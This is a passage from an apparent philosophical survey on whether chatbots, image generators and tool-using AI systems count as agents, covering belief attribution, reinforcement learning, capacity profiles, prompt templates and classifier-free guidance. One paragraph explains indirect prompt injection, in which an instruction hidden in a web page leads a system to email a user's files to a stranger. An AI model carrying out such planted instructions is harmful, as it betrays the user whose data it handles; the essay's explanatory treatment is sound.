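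Cappelen and Dever treat answering a question as evidence of beliefs and goals, as we ordinarily do. They don't claim that answering consists in having beliefs and goals, or that it guarantees them. Someone who agrees that a chatbot has told him the capital of Spain, but denies that it knows the capital, has to explain how he finds out what anyone knows. Teachers set exams because correct answers are a sign of knowledge. If they aren't a sign of it in a chatbot, there must be a relevant difference, and Cappelen and Dever want the sceptic to identify it.

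Most opponents will instead reject the starting point and deny that the chatbot literally understands or answers. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. They say that we hardly ever take a refrigerator to have beliefs or discover that a neighbour has none, and that, if pressed, they would put our reliability well above 99 per cent. They add that ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed a few simple rules, fooled people briefly at most. People have now talked with language models for far longer, and many still judge that the models say and believe things.

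But our excellent record of recognising minds comes from a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. It shows that we can tell people from refrigerators, but not that we can tell a thing with beliefs from a thing trained on an enormous amount of writing by people with beliefs. Cappelen and Dever admit that if we detect minds mainly by recognising people, we shouldn't expect to be reliable about language models. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. That is weak support, because the author of a story decides whether a creature has a mind, so the reader can't be mistaken in accepting that it does.

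Their argument is more effective against the claim that a chatbot is "just autocomplete". A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it can still be a great painting. Likewise, describing how a model computes the next token does not by itself show that the model believes nothing.

### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. In supervised learning, developers give a system inputs with the correct outputs and adjust it to reproduce those outputs. An image classifier, for example, learns to output "cat" for pictures of cats. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output can change the situation the system faces next, and training takes this into account.

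A common form of reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot can pick up a coin worth 1 and stop, or open a door, which earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 5 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the coin is worth 1 and the door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Training therefore makes the robot more likely to open the door because of what opening it leads to. Butlin describes this kind of learning as sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs. He concludes that systems trained in this way are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not.

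A robot might learn to open the door purely as a habit, without representing what is behind it. Butlin thinks a robot could act for reasons if it also had a model of its environment and used it to search forward, comparing what would happen if it opened the door with what would happen if it took the coin. Such a robot comes close to meeting Anscombe's test. If we ask why it opened the door, we can answer that the larger reward was behind it, a fact that the robot represented and that led it to act.

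Butlin's distinction applies differently to the three kinds of system in this dispute. In the first stage of its training, a language model never learns from the effects of its own output, and neither does an image generator that has only learned to estimate noise. The best candidate for agency is a tool-using system that developers have trained by reinforcement on whole tasks. If it runs a test, it receives an error message it would not otherwise have seen, and training can reward it for running the test because of what the message lets it do later. Such a system may be an agent by Butlin's standard, but whether it acts for reasons depends on whether it really looks ahead. Experiments on its goals and plans are needed to show whether it does.

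### Thermostats and lookup tables

The intentional stance seems to count too many things as agents, because it works even on a thermostat. List replies that we should treat something as a choosing agent only if doing so explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because we can already predict everything it will do from the temperature and the set point.

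List says the same of a simple chess computer, since we could describe it as a deterministic rule that takes each position to the next. This is less convincing, because nobody could write out such a rule position by position for a strong program. The short way to state the rule is that the program plays whichever move scores best by its objective function, and that seems to reintroduce the goal, as List observes in a footnote. Butlin's standard also appears to count a chess program as acting for reasons if it learned by reinforcement and searches ahead. Ward offers a way to separate such cases, which is to say that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A thermostat hardly adapts at all, and a chess program adapts only within chess.

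The philosopher Ned Block raised a different problem with behavioural tests. He imagined a machine that stores a gigantic table of every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply for each point in it. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any conversational test up to that length, and the intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as a person's. Yet the machine only looks up replies, and it would be very odd to say that it believed what it printed.

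Block's machine is a serious problem for anyone who defines having beliefs by behaviour, as Dennett's formula appears to do. It matters much less if behaviour is only evidence of belief. Cappelen and Dever compare this to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. We already knew he could conceivably be innocent, so that bare possibility doesn't make the knife weaker evidence. The machine's table of conversations also couldn't be built. If a user could choose among only 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, the table would have to store 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so any real system that converses well must work some other way.

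Researchers can also check whether a model is only looking up memorised answers. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a model on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 11 plus 3 is 2. At first the model memorised the training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. After much more training, it learned a general method, equivalent to adding the numbers on a circle, and then lost the memorised answers. Similarly, the Othello model played just as well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training data.

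### Useful descriptions and unstable answers

A description can be useful without being true. Sailors can navigate by imagining that the stars move around the Earth on a great sphere, and "the system wants to pass the tests" may likewise be useful but false. List answers that intentional explanations may be indispensable as well as useful, and that a low-level description of a system doesn't make a high-level one false. For example, people have reasons for what they do even though their behavior can also be described in terms of neurons.

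However, an explanation may be indispensable to us only because we can't do the calculations. The better reply uses List's third condition. If a state inside the system represents something, and changing that state changes the system's behavior as the explanation predicts, then the explanation has identified a real cause. The Othello experiment showed this for the model's representation of the board. To defend a claim about what a system wants, researchers would have to show the same for a goal.

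Even then, philosophers might disagree about whether the state was a belief or a desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares two versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. One version, which derives from David Lewis, takes the roles from common sense, such as the role beliefs are commonly thought to play in guiding action. Developers design some tool-using systems to store plans and observations in ordinary sentences that play roughly these roles, so this version implies almost directly that the systems have beliefs and desires. The other version, psychofunctionalism, takes the roles from scientific psychology and may not imply this, because the systems work so differently inside from people.

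Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection may be that a model's apparent beliefs can shift with the wording of the question. Ward likewise notes that language models may react to irrelevant features of a prompt. If a model endorses a claim under one phrasing and rejects it under another, someone taking the intentional stance has no settled belief to attribute to it.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the one playing chess with you today doesn't care about the poetry another wrote for you yesterday. Or perhaps the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tells different people different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. Both replies can explain away too much, because if any inconsistency can count as a new agent or a lie, no pattern of answers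 could show that the model lacked beliefs. Either reply needs independent evidence, such as the same goal appearing under many different prompts.

People are inconsistent too. Patients are more willing to have an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate, but we don't infer that they have no beliefs. Whether we should credit a system with beliefs depends on how much of its behaviour stays the same when the wording changes, which can vary by subject. If a chatbot names Paris as the capital of France however the question is worded, but changes its answer to a moral question at the slightest hint from the user, we have some reason to credit it with a belief about Paris and very little reason to credit it with a moral view.

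## Views between the two: agency in degrees and agency without a mind

There may be no single answer to whether a chatbot is an agent if it can deserve credit for a belief about Paris but none for a moral view. Several philosophers reject the choice between agent and instrument. Some measure how much agency a system has, and of what kind. Others keep a yes-or-no test but don't model it on the adult human mind.

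### Agency without intelligence

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a test for agency that does not require a mind. Under this test, a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without something outside directly causing the change, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Floridi and Sanders also argued that such a system can be accountable for harm without being responsible for it, but one can accept the test without accepting this claim.

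Whether a system passes depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, repeat Floridi's example of wine. A taster considers its taste, while a buyer considers its maker, region, vintage and price, and each description suits its purpose. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer only in French from now on, and it does. At the level of the conversation, the chatbot is adaptable, because the user's instruction has changed the rule it follows in answering. At the level of the weights, nothing has changed, because the same function is running on a longer text. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone who calls the chatbot adaptable has to specify the level.

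Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi and Sanders count too many things as agents. She quotes a definition from their article under which a human being and an earthquake are both agents, since both change their surroundings, and she asks what the word "agent" then adds to "cause". This is a good objection to that definition, but Floridi and Sanders' three criteria exclude earthquakes, which do not revise their own rules in response to what happens to them. The criteria still include a lot of ordinary software, such as a spam filter that checks for mail on its own schedule and learns from the user's corrections.

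In 2023 Floridi described language models as agents without intelligence. Van Lier quotes him as saying that people have "liberated agency from intelligence", because a system can now act successfully without understanding anything. Drawing on Nyholm's idea of collaboration, she replies that a chatbot produces a meaningful text only together with an intelligent user, who has to write a suitable prompt and correct the result. Her reply fairly described how people used chatbots in 2023, but it is less true of a tool-using system that tests and corrects its own work.

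In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reverse Floridi's phrase and call language models "(collective) intelligence without agency". They think a model makes the intelligence in a huge body of human writing available without doing anything on its own account. They disagree with Floridi more about what counts as acting than about what the systems do. Floridi thinks it is enough to have the right sort of effect on one's surroundings, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros think an action needs a purpose that belongs to whatever performs it.

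### Profiles of capacities

Another approach is to stop looking for one property. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, measures a system on five dimensions:

1. Goal-directedness: it seeks out certain states in many situations and tries to keep them when something disturbs them.
2. Autonomy: it can start behaving without anyone setting it off and, at a higher level, relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
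3. Efficacy: it can affect the world without someone else's help.
4. Planning: it can make decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
5. Acting for reasons: it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing some and rejecting others.

Dung calls the fifth dimension "intentionality", but he means intentional action, not aboutness. None of the five dimensions requires consciousness by definition, although he leaves open whether a system without it could in fact score highly on all of them.

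Only some pairs of profiles can be ranked. A has more agency than B if A scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. If A scores higher on planning and B on efficacy, neither has more agency overall, just as neither of two people is simply "bigger" if one is taller and the other heavier.

Dung still requires some goal-directedness for agency, because the other four abilities are abilities to pursue goals. He sets this threshold low by using Dennett's test for having a goal. Bacteria and chess programs pass, but a pocket calculator fails because it has no state that it keeps seeking. Even a language model that has had only its first stage of training passes, with the goal of predicting text accurately. But without tools it lacks autonomy and efficacy, because it runs only when prompted and can only output text for someone else to act on.

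Chai and Railton use seven capacities instead:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, one's own state and the behaviours available.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and directing one's resources towards them.
3. Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria.
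5. Planning and self-monitoring: working out and carrying through sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when things do not turn out as expected and revising one's expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less without outside control.

They give two examples of systems with a low profile. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A "smart" robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering around it, sets off from time to time to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent of a limited kind. A grain of sand may follow a path like the larva's, but only because the current carries it. They add that people don't usually count an image classifier as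 an agent, since it only predicts and categorises.

The ratings below are this author's application of Chai and Railton's list of capacities to a chatbot, an image model and a tool-using system. Chai and Railton do not rate such systems capacity by capacity. The chatbot has no tools or saved memory, the image model works by removing noise, and developers have trained the tool-using system by reinforcement learning on whole tasks.

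| Capacity | Chatbot without tools | Image model | Tool-using system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Some. Language models can represent a situation such as an Othello board, but the chatbot learns about its surroundings only from what users give it. | Low. It represents how captions go with pictures, but detects nothing beyond the prompt and the noisy picture. | High. It reads files and error messages, and has a list of the tools it can use. |
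| Goal-directedness | Some. Training favours answers that score well, but its apparent aims can shift with the wording of a prompt. | Low. Each step brings the picture closer to one that fits the caption, but it pursues nothing after the last step. | High. If one way of completing a task fails, it tries another. |
| Expectation | Unclear. It computes how probable each token is, which differs from how good the result would be. | None. It estimates noise and does not compare options. | Unclear. It can write out the likely results of several options, but the written comparison may not be what determines its choice. |
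| Decision-making | Low. It can answer, refuse or ask a question, but all of these are text. | None. It can only produce a picture. | Some. Its output determines which tool runs next and when to stop. |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Some. It can write a plan and correct it, but someone else must carry it out. | None. A program fixes the sequence of steps in advance. | High. It divides up a task, tests the results and revises its plan. |
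| Learning | Low. It can use a correction later in the same conversation, but its weights stay fixed. | None. After training, one picture makes no difference to the next. | Some. It adjusts to unexpected results and may save notes, but its weights usually stay fixed. |
| Autonomy | Low. It does nothing until someone sends a prompt. | Low. It starts with a prompt and stops with a picture. | Some. It can take many steps unsupervised, but a person usually sets the task. |

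By Dung's rule of comparison, the tool-using system has more agency than either of the others, because it rates at least as high on every capacity and higher on most. The chatbot can represent far more than the robot vacuum cleaner and can write a plan, but the vacuum cleaner starts by itself and keeps what it learns about the room. If these ratings are right, neither of those two has more agency overall. Someone who feels that the chatbot is obviously more of an agent is probably giving a lot of weight to its command of language, which isn't one of the seven capacities.

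The result also depends on which dimensions one chooses. Chai and Railton do not list efficacy as a separate dimension. Dung does, and has to accept the awkward consequence that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, has diminished agency, although she may score highly on everything else. It seems more natural to say that she is as much of an agent as she ever was but can do less. If that is right, then connecting a chatbot to a web browser and a bank account makes it more powerful, but makes it more of an agent only if it then plans or learns in new ways.

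### Goals that come from a history

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think that profiles miss a difference in kind. People treat something differently once they take it to be an agent. The owner of a cat that likes pushing things off tables learns to expect this and stops leaving mugs there. People rely on machines, but they trust other people with responsibilities, and it matters whether a system that merely resembles an agent gets the same trust. They therefore want a threshold for agency, but not the usual philosophical one, which they think excludes most animals as well as machines.

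On their account, three things influence what an agent does: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend) and its environment. Its actions also change all three. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. Their example is a capuchin monkey that wants food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then start trying to crack open any object it comes across.

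They apply this test to two systems from 2023. One is Coscientist, in which the language model GPT-4 controlled a web search, a reader for technical documents, a program for running code and the equipment of a real chemistry laboratory. When asked to perform a chemical reaction, it could look up the conditions, calculate the quantities and run the experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge it more like a tool than an agent because it had a fixed set of four modules and its memory reset after each experiment, so nothing it did could affect what it later pursued.

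The other system is a simulated town called Smallville, whose characters run on ChatGPT. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job, personality and relationships. A program records what happens to the character, retrieves relevant memories before each action, and now and then has the model summarise them in a "reflection" such as "I like music". When the researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say the characters fit their model and could count as genuine agents within the simulation, though the researchers who built Smallville made no such claim. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a system that combined Smallville's kind of memory with a version of Coscientist's modules that it could adapt would be a serious candidate for agency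 in the real world.

A tool-using system that saves notes between tasks and writes new programs for its own later use comes close to that description. Whether it fits depends on what counts as a new goal. If it decides to repair a broken test before continuing, it has formed a goal that nobody gave it, but only as a means to finish the task. The monkey's interest in cracking things open, by contrast, seems to have outgrown the search for food. If sub-goals are enough, many tool-using systems already meet this part of the description. If a new goal must matter to the system apart from the task, even the party guests in Smallville probably didn't have one.

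### Whose norms?

Barandiaran and Almendros set a stricter threshold, which they take from work on living things. An agent must meet three conditions:

1. Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
2. Normativity: things can go well or badly for it by norms that arise from its own need to keep going.
3. Interactional asymmetry: it regulates its dealings with its surroundings by those norms, and so is the source of what it does.

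A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its metabolism keeps building the parts and membrane it is made of, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks. But Barandiaran and Almendros don't restrict agency to metabolism. A person's habits can also sustain one another and form an identity with its own standards, as when someone who sees herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right.

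Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and meets the third only in part. People build it and keep it running, and it is not at risk of falling apart if it answers badly. Its developers choose the error measure that training reduces. It needs a prompt to start, although feeding its output back into it gives it some influence over what happens next, and tools and memory increase that influence. They also argue that a model does not notice its mistakes unless someone asks about them. This is out of date, because models trained to reason at length now often correct themselves unprompted. But their main point still holds, because a system that catches its own errors may still be judging them by a standard that someone else gave it.

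Symons and Abumusab start from the same three conditions, as Barandiaran and others stated them in 2009, and argue that chatbots can meet them at the level of conversation. A chatbot is a distinguishable participant in a conversation, so it has at least a minimal individuality there. It also adjusts its replies by its own rules, such as the 23 rules for ethical conversation built into the chatbot Sparrow. Symons and Abumusab conclude that chatbots have a minimal social agency, quite unlike an adult's.

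The disagreement is about what makes a norm a system's own. For Symons and Abumusab, it is enough that Sparrow's rules are inside Sparrow and shape its output. Barandiaran and Almendros require the norms to come from the system's own activity, and Sparrow's came from its developers. As with goals in Bryson's argument from function, coming from outside can't be enough to disqualify a norm, since people get most of theirs from others too. Barandiaran and Almendros can say that a person's norms become hers when her way of life comes to depend on them, but they then have to explain why software could never depend on its norms in a similar way. They don't claim that it couldn't, and leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital agency.

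Symons and Abumusab also have a practical reason for rejecting thresholds. Suppose a Tesla crashes on autopilot. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, investigators need to know which decisions the car made and how competent it was in those conditions, since a system may cope well on a motorway and badly in a crowded city. Symons and Abumusab think that denying that the car is an agent makes these questions harder to ask. But investigators can ask them about any complicated machine. Anti-lock brakes, which Symons and Abumusab also discuss, adjust the pressure on each wheel faster than a driver can consciously react, and an engineer can find out what they did without deciding whether they are agents. Chatbots may change friendships and business meetings, but the telephone did too, so such changes don't show that a system is an agent.

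Something that isn't an agent can also change the agency of the people who use it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a writer whose software keeps suggesting the next few words, based on her earlier documents and what she has just typed. She may keep a suggested sentence and regard it as hers although she did not write it. They call this "midtended" agency, because it lies between intentions formed entirely in the head and the use of passive aids such as a notebook, which extends what she can think but doesn't suggest what to think next. If they are right, the instrument view needs some revision even where the software is not an agent. That view tends to assume that the user already knows what she wants and the tool helps her get it, but this software helps form what she wants to say.

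### Different capacities for different purposes

Agency can come in degrees and still have thresholds. Height comes in degrees, but a fairground ride can have a minimum height and a doorway a maximum. These limits depend on their purpose, and Dung suggests that the capacities relevant to agency likewise depend on why one is asking.

One reason to ask about a system's agency is that it may affect the system's moral status, meaning whether it matters morally for its own sake. On the dominant view, moral status depends on being able to have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but some philosophers think a kind of agency might be enough. Dung does not endorse their view, but he says that if it is true, the relevant capacity may be the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them. Another reason is the danger that a system will gather power against people's wishes. Dung identifies goal-directedness,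 autonomy, efficacy and planning as relevant to this danger, and he finds it unclear whether reflection would make a system more or less dangerous. A system could therefore be enough of an agent to be dangerous without being enough of one for people to owe it anything. Even if "it's only a tool" is a good reply to someone who wants rights for such a system, it does not address worries about what the system will do.

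This removes some of the dispute, such as the part of Harari and Margaryan's disagreement that is only about how much the word "agent" requires. The disagreement about meaning remains, because the profiles use words such as "represent", "goal" and "expect". Dung ascribes goals to a system whenever that is useful, and he assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible. Those are reasonable choices for comparing AI systems, but they will not persuade someone who doubts that any of those systems has goals. Searle could accept every rating in the table and add that the chatbot's representations have only derived intentionality. He would then regard a tool-using system as an instrument, though a far more complicated one than a thermostat.

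## Why control by natural language does not settle the question

People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that they can control an AI system in ordinary language. Some conclude that it is an agent because it converses. If you ask a colleague to book a meeting room, she understands you and does it, and a system that takes the same request and replies that the room is booked seems to do the same. Others conclude that it is a tool because it does what you tell it to, much as a heater warms the room when you turn a dial.

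Neither conclusion follows, because a thing can take instructions in words without being an agent, and can be an agent without taking instructions in words:

| | Takes instructions in words | Does not take instructions in words |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | Human assistant | Fox |
| **Not an agent** | Voice-controlled lamp | Hammer |

Whether something can be controlled by natural language does not determine whether it is an agent. A voice-controlled lamp comes on when someone says "lights on", but nobody thinks this makes it an agent in the philosophical sense. A human assistant does what her employer tells her, and she is still an agent. A fox is also an agent, because it stalks a rabbit when it wants to eat, although nobody can tell it to.

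The lamp example doesn't fully refute the first conclusion. The lamp responds to a few phrases, whereas a chatbot can discuss almost anything, and there is no undisputed example of a non-agent that can do that. Open-ended conversation might therefore be good evidence of agency, though not proof. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what a system does with the words.

### What a prompt does

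Suppose you ask a chatbot for the capital of Peru. A program inserts your question into a template, with markers that label it as the user's turn and then open the assistant's turn. The program converts this text into tokens and runs the model on them. The model computes probabilities for the next token, as it would for any other text. Because the text ends where an assistant's reply would begin, the probable continuation is an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the markers as structural delimiters that have no meaning of their own but that the model learns to parse.

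The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a template with four roles for Google's DiffusionGemma: the system (usually the developer's instructions), the user, the model, and any tool that returns a result. If the user attaches a photograph, a placeholder marks its position, and the model receives numbers computed from the photograph there instead of numbers that stand for a word.

Some templates also add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. The template for the model Dream-7B, reproduced in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), puts "You are a helpful assistant" before the user's text. Sentences like this help produce the character a chatbot presents, though whether the character or the model would be the agent is a separate question.

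The role markers can change the output. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a passage the same and changed only the role it was assigned to, and this affected whether models openly flagged an error in it. The result shows that "who said this" reaches the model as one more feature of the text. It isn't evidence that the models lack minds, since people also check a stranger's sums more carefully than their own.

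Obedience does not necessarily make a system its user's tool. Instructions and information arrive in the same stream, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and a poorly protected system may carry it out when it reads the page. The system might, for example, email the user's files to a stranger. *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), an essay on the history of prompts, describes this as indirect prompt injection.

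An image model uses words differently. Aboulalaâ (2026) gives the example prompt "a photo of futuristic cars" in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers. The image network then receives the noisy picture, the current step number and the vectors, and estimates the noise.

Most such systems make the prompt count for more by a method called classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then combines the two estimates, in the form that *How Much To Guide* (2025) gives apart from the symbols:

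e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

Here e is the estimate of the noise that the program will use, and w is a number called the guidance scale. The part in square brackets is the difference that the prompt makes to the estimate, so w controls how much the program exaggerates that difference. The prompt has no effect if w is 0, and the formula gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt if w is 1.

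Suppose a pixel has a current value of 0.90, the network estimates its noise at 0.20 without the prompt and 0.26 with it, and w is 5. Then e = 0.20 + 5 × (0.26 − 0.20) = 0.50. If the program removes a tenth of the estimated noise at this step, the pixel drops to 0.85. Without the prompt, it would have dropped to 0.88. (Real programs also rescale the pixel, and many add a little fresh noise.) The program does this for every pixel, often millions of numbers in all, and repeats it at each step, so these small differences add up to a picture of cars.

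Ho and Salimans got both estimates from one network by randomly leaving out the description during part of its training. Guidance makes the pictures more alike as w increases, but it can improve their quality a great deal. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that raising w from 1 to 1.5 in one model cut a standard measure of the statistical distance between generated and real pictures from 9.62 to 2.27.

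### Changing the interface and keeping the model

The formula does not require the prompt to be a sentence. Ho and Salimans steered their model with labels from a fixed list of categories, such as "malamute", a breed of sled dog, instead of sentences. A user could also set the numbers in the vector with sliders. Some encoders give similar vectors to a picture and a matching caption, so a user could supply a photograph of a red barn instead of the words "a red barn".

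Suppose that a typed prompt and a set of sliders produce exactly the same vector, and that the program starts from the same noise and draws the same random numbers. The network then makes the same estimates at each step and produces the same picture. If the model chose the colours when the user typed, it also chose them when the user moved the sliders. Most people would be much less inclined to say so about the sliders, but the only difference is how the vector was made. The example shows that using words doesn't determine whether the model chose the colours, though it leaves open whether the model chose them in both cases or in neither.

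The artist Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Interface as Stage, AI as Theater*, argues that the request itself is a piece of staging. During training, a caption describes a real picture that lies under the noise. When a user types a prompt, there is no picture under the noise, so Salvaggio calls the prompt a "false caption". A more accurate interface, he suggests, would show the user a noisy image and ask what it might have been a picture of. People would then think of the program as an extremely unreliable tool for repairing pictures, and not as an artist taking a commission. (Whether writing the false caption makes the user the author of the picture is a further matter, which copyright offices and courts have had to consider.)

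Salvaggio is right that the familiar interface encourages a particular interpretation of what the model does. But his own description is also an interpretation, and calling an image model a repair tool doesn't settle whether it is an agent or an instrument any more than calling a chatbot "just autocomplete" does. He wrote the essay just after OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 3, and some of his conclusions about language models, such as that they could never reject a premise, are no longer true.

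A similar argument applies to simple phone assistants. The software company Explosion asks developers to imagine an application that can show the weather, check a calendar, call the user's mother and tell a joke. When the user clicks in a graphical interface, the program checks which button the coordinates fall on. If the user types a sentence instead, the program turns the words into numbers and checks which of the four functions they fall nearest to. The sentence selects a function, as a click does, and the application can still do only those four things.

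Typed commands are also much older than today's chatbots. *The Prompt as Practice* traces them to the shared computers of the early 1960s, and notes that a personal computer of 1977 typically started up ready for its owner to type in a programming language. The essay cites an analysis by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, according to which typing commands encourages users to think of themselves as talking to the computer, while icons encourage them to think of themselves as handling objects. But the same program deletes the same file whether the user types "delete" or drags the file to a picture of a bin.

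In 1997 Shneiderman debated "interface agents" with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. He defended what he called direct manipulation, in which the screen shows the things a user cares about and the user changes them in quick, reversible steps. He thought this let people see what they were doing, predict what would happen and take responsibility for the result. Maes replied that people had too much to keep track of to do everything themselves. She wanted software to learn a user's habits and act on the user's behalf, for example by filtering mail or recommending music. But she didn't think such software needed a face or a humanlike personality, or that it should replace direct manipulation.

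The debate was therefore mostly about initiative, meaning how much a program should do without the user directing each step. Initiative can vary independently of whether the user types, talks or clicks. An engineer can now press a button that starts a tool-using system on several hours of work. That work involves far more of the initiative Maes wanted than dimming a lamp in response to a spoken sentence.

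It is harder to change a chatbot's interface in this way, because language is its product as well as the means of controlling it. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had no chat window. Salvaggio gave it a series of instructions for performances in the style of the Fluxus art movement, pressed enter, and got more of them. He made no request, and the process seemed to him more like a transaction than a conversation. But GPT-2 also lacked the later training that makes a model answer questions, so comparing it with ChatGPT varies both the model and the interface. A fairer comparison would use the same finished model in a chatbot and in a mail program that sorts complaints by urgency, with no person talking to it. If the model has beliefs in the chat window, it is hard to see why it would have none in the mail program.

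Some sociologists would reject the comparison. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that agency is a status people give to one another and sometimes to machines, rather than a property a thing has by itself, and that it can vary with the observer and the setting. They cite a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who talked with a chatbot found it agentic and others did not. On this account, hiding the model inside a mail program could remove its agency, because nobody would treat it as an agent any more.

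Timaite and Castelle have a good practical reason to study how people talk about AI systems as agents. They worry, as Bryson does, that companies will use such talk to avoid blame. But whether people regard a system as an agent is a different question from whether it acts for reasons, just as a fox alone in a wood is hunting whether or not anyone regards it as a hunter.

### How much fluent speech is worth as evidence

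Descartes thought that appropriate speech was the only reliable outward sign of thought. As Freire and colleagues explain, he accepted that a machine might utter particular words when someone did particular things to it, but denied that it could arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations people can respond to. Turing later proposed a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. For centuries, conversation was in practice excellent evidence of a mind, because nothing without a mind could keep up a varied conversation.

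Its value depends on how likely such speech would be if there were no mind behind it. Probability theory makes this precise. Let the "odds" of a claim be the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(speech | mind) / P(speech | no mind)

The final fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the speech is if the thing has a mind than if it doesn't. Having a mind can mean just having beliefs and goals here. All the numbers below are illustrative.

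Suppose an unfamiliar creature lands in a field, and you think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a mind, or odds of 1 to 9. It then converses fluently. Suppose the chance of it doing so is 95 per cent if it has a mind and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.001 = 950, so the odds become 950 to 9, and you should now be about 99 per cent sure that it has a mind.

Now suppose you give a language model the same 10 per cent chance of having a mind. Its developers trained it on a vast amount of human speech and writing and kept adjusting it until it was fluent, so you might expect a 90 per cent chance of fluency even if it has no mind. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Even if the model speaks as well as the creature, its fluency should raise your confidence only from 10 per cent to about 10.5.

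The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a closely related difficulty in testing for sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. He calls it the gaming problem. Researchers look for behavioural signs of sentience in animals, such as a crab tending its wound, which the crab hasn't learned by reading about injured animals. But a language model has learned from text in which people display and describe those same signs. It can reproduce them because doing so serves its training objective, whether or not it feels anything.

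A likelihood ratio close to 1 isn't evidence against a mind either. If you thought before the conversation that language models had a 60 per cent chance of having beliefs, perhaps because of the Othello experiment, you should still think so afterwards. Obedience is also very weak evidence about whether chatbots are agents, because developers train them to follow instructions and we should expect them to do so either way.

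The weak point in the argument is the figure of 90 per cent. Training selects for fluency however it is produced, and someone who thinks like Cappelen and Dever can say that every practicable way of producing it, unlike Block's table of conversations, involves having beliefs. If the chance of getting this sort of fluency without a mind is 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 9.5, and your confidence should rise from 10 per cent to about 51. So training a model to sound human doesn't by itself make its speech worthless as evidence. To dismiss the speech, one must also think that training could produce it without producing beliefs. Experiments on what happens inside the model might settle whether it could, but listening to more of the speech won't.

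Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further and holds that no behaviour could settle the matter. In his view, making a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. A position isn't a kind of behaviour, so a model could not show that it had one by talking, however well. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

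Fenoglio may be right about commitments, since perfectly imitating a judge's speech doesn't make anyone a judge. But a fox acts without holding any position like a judge's. If his argument works, it shows that conversation can't establish that a chatbot is accountable for what it says. It leaves open whether conversation is evidence that the chatbot has goals.

### What people attribute to a system that talks

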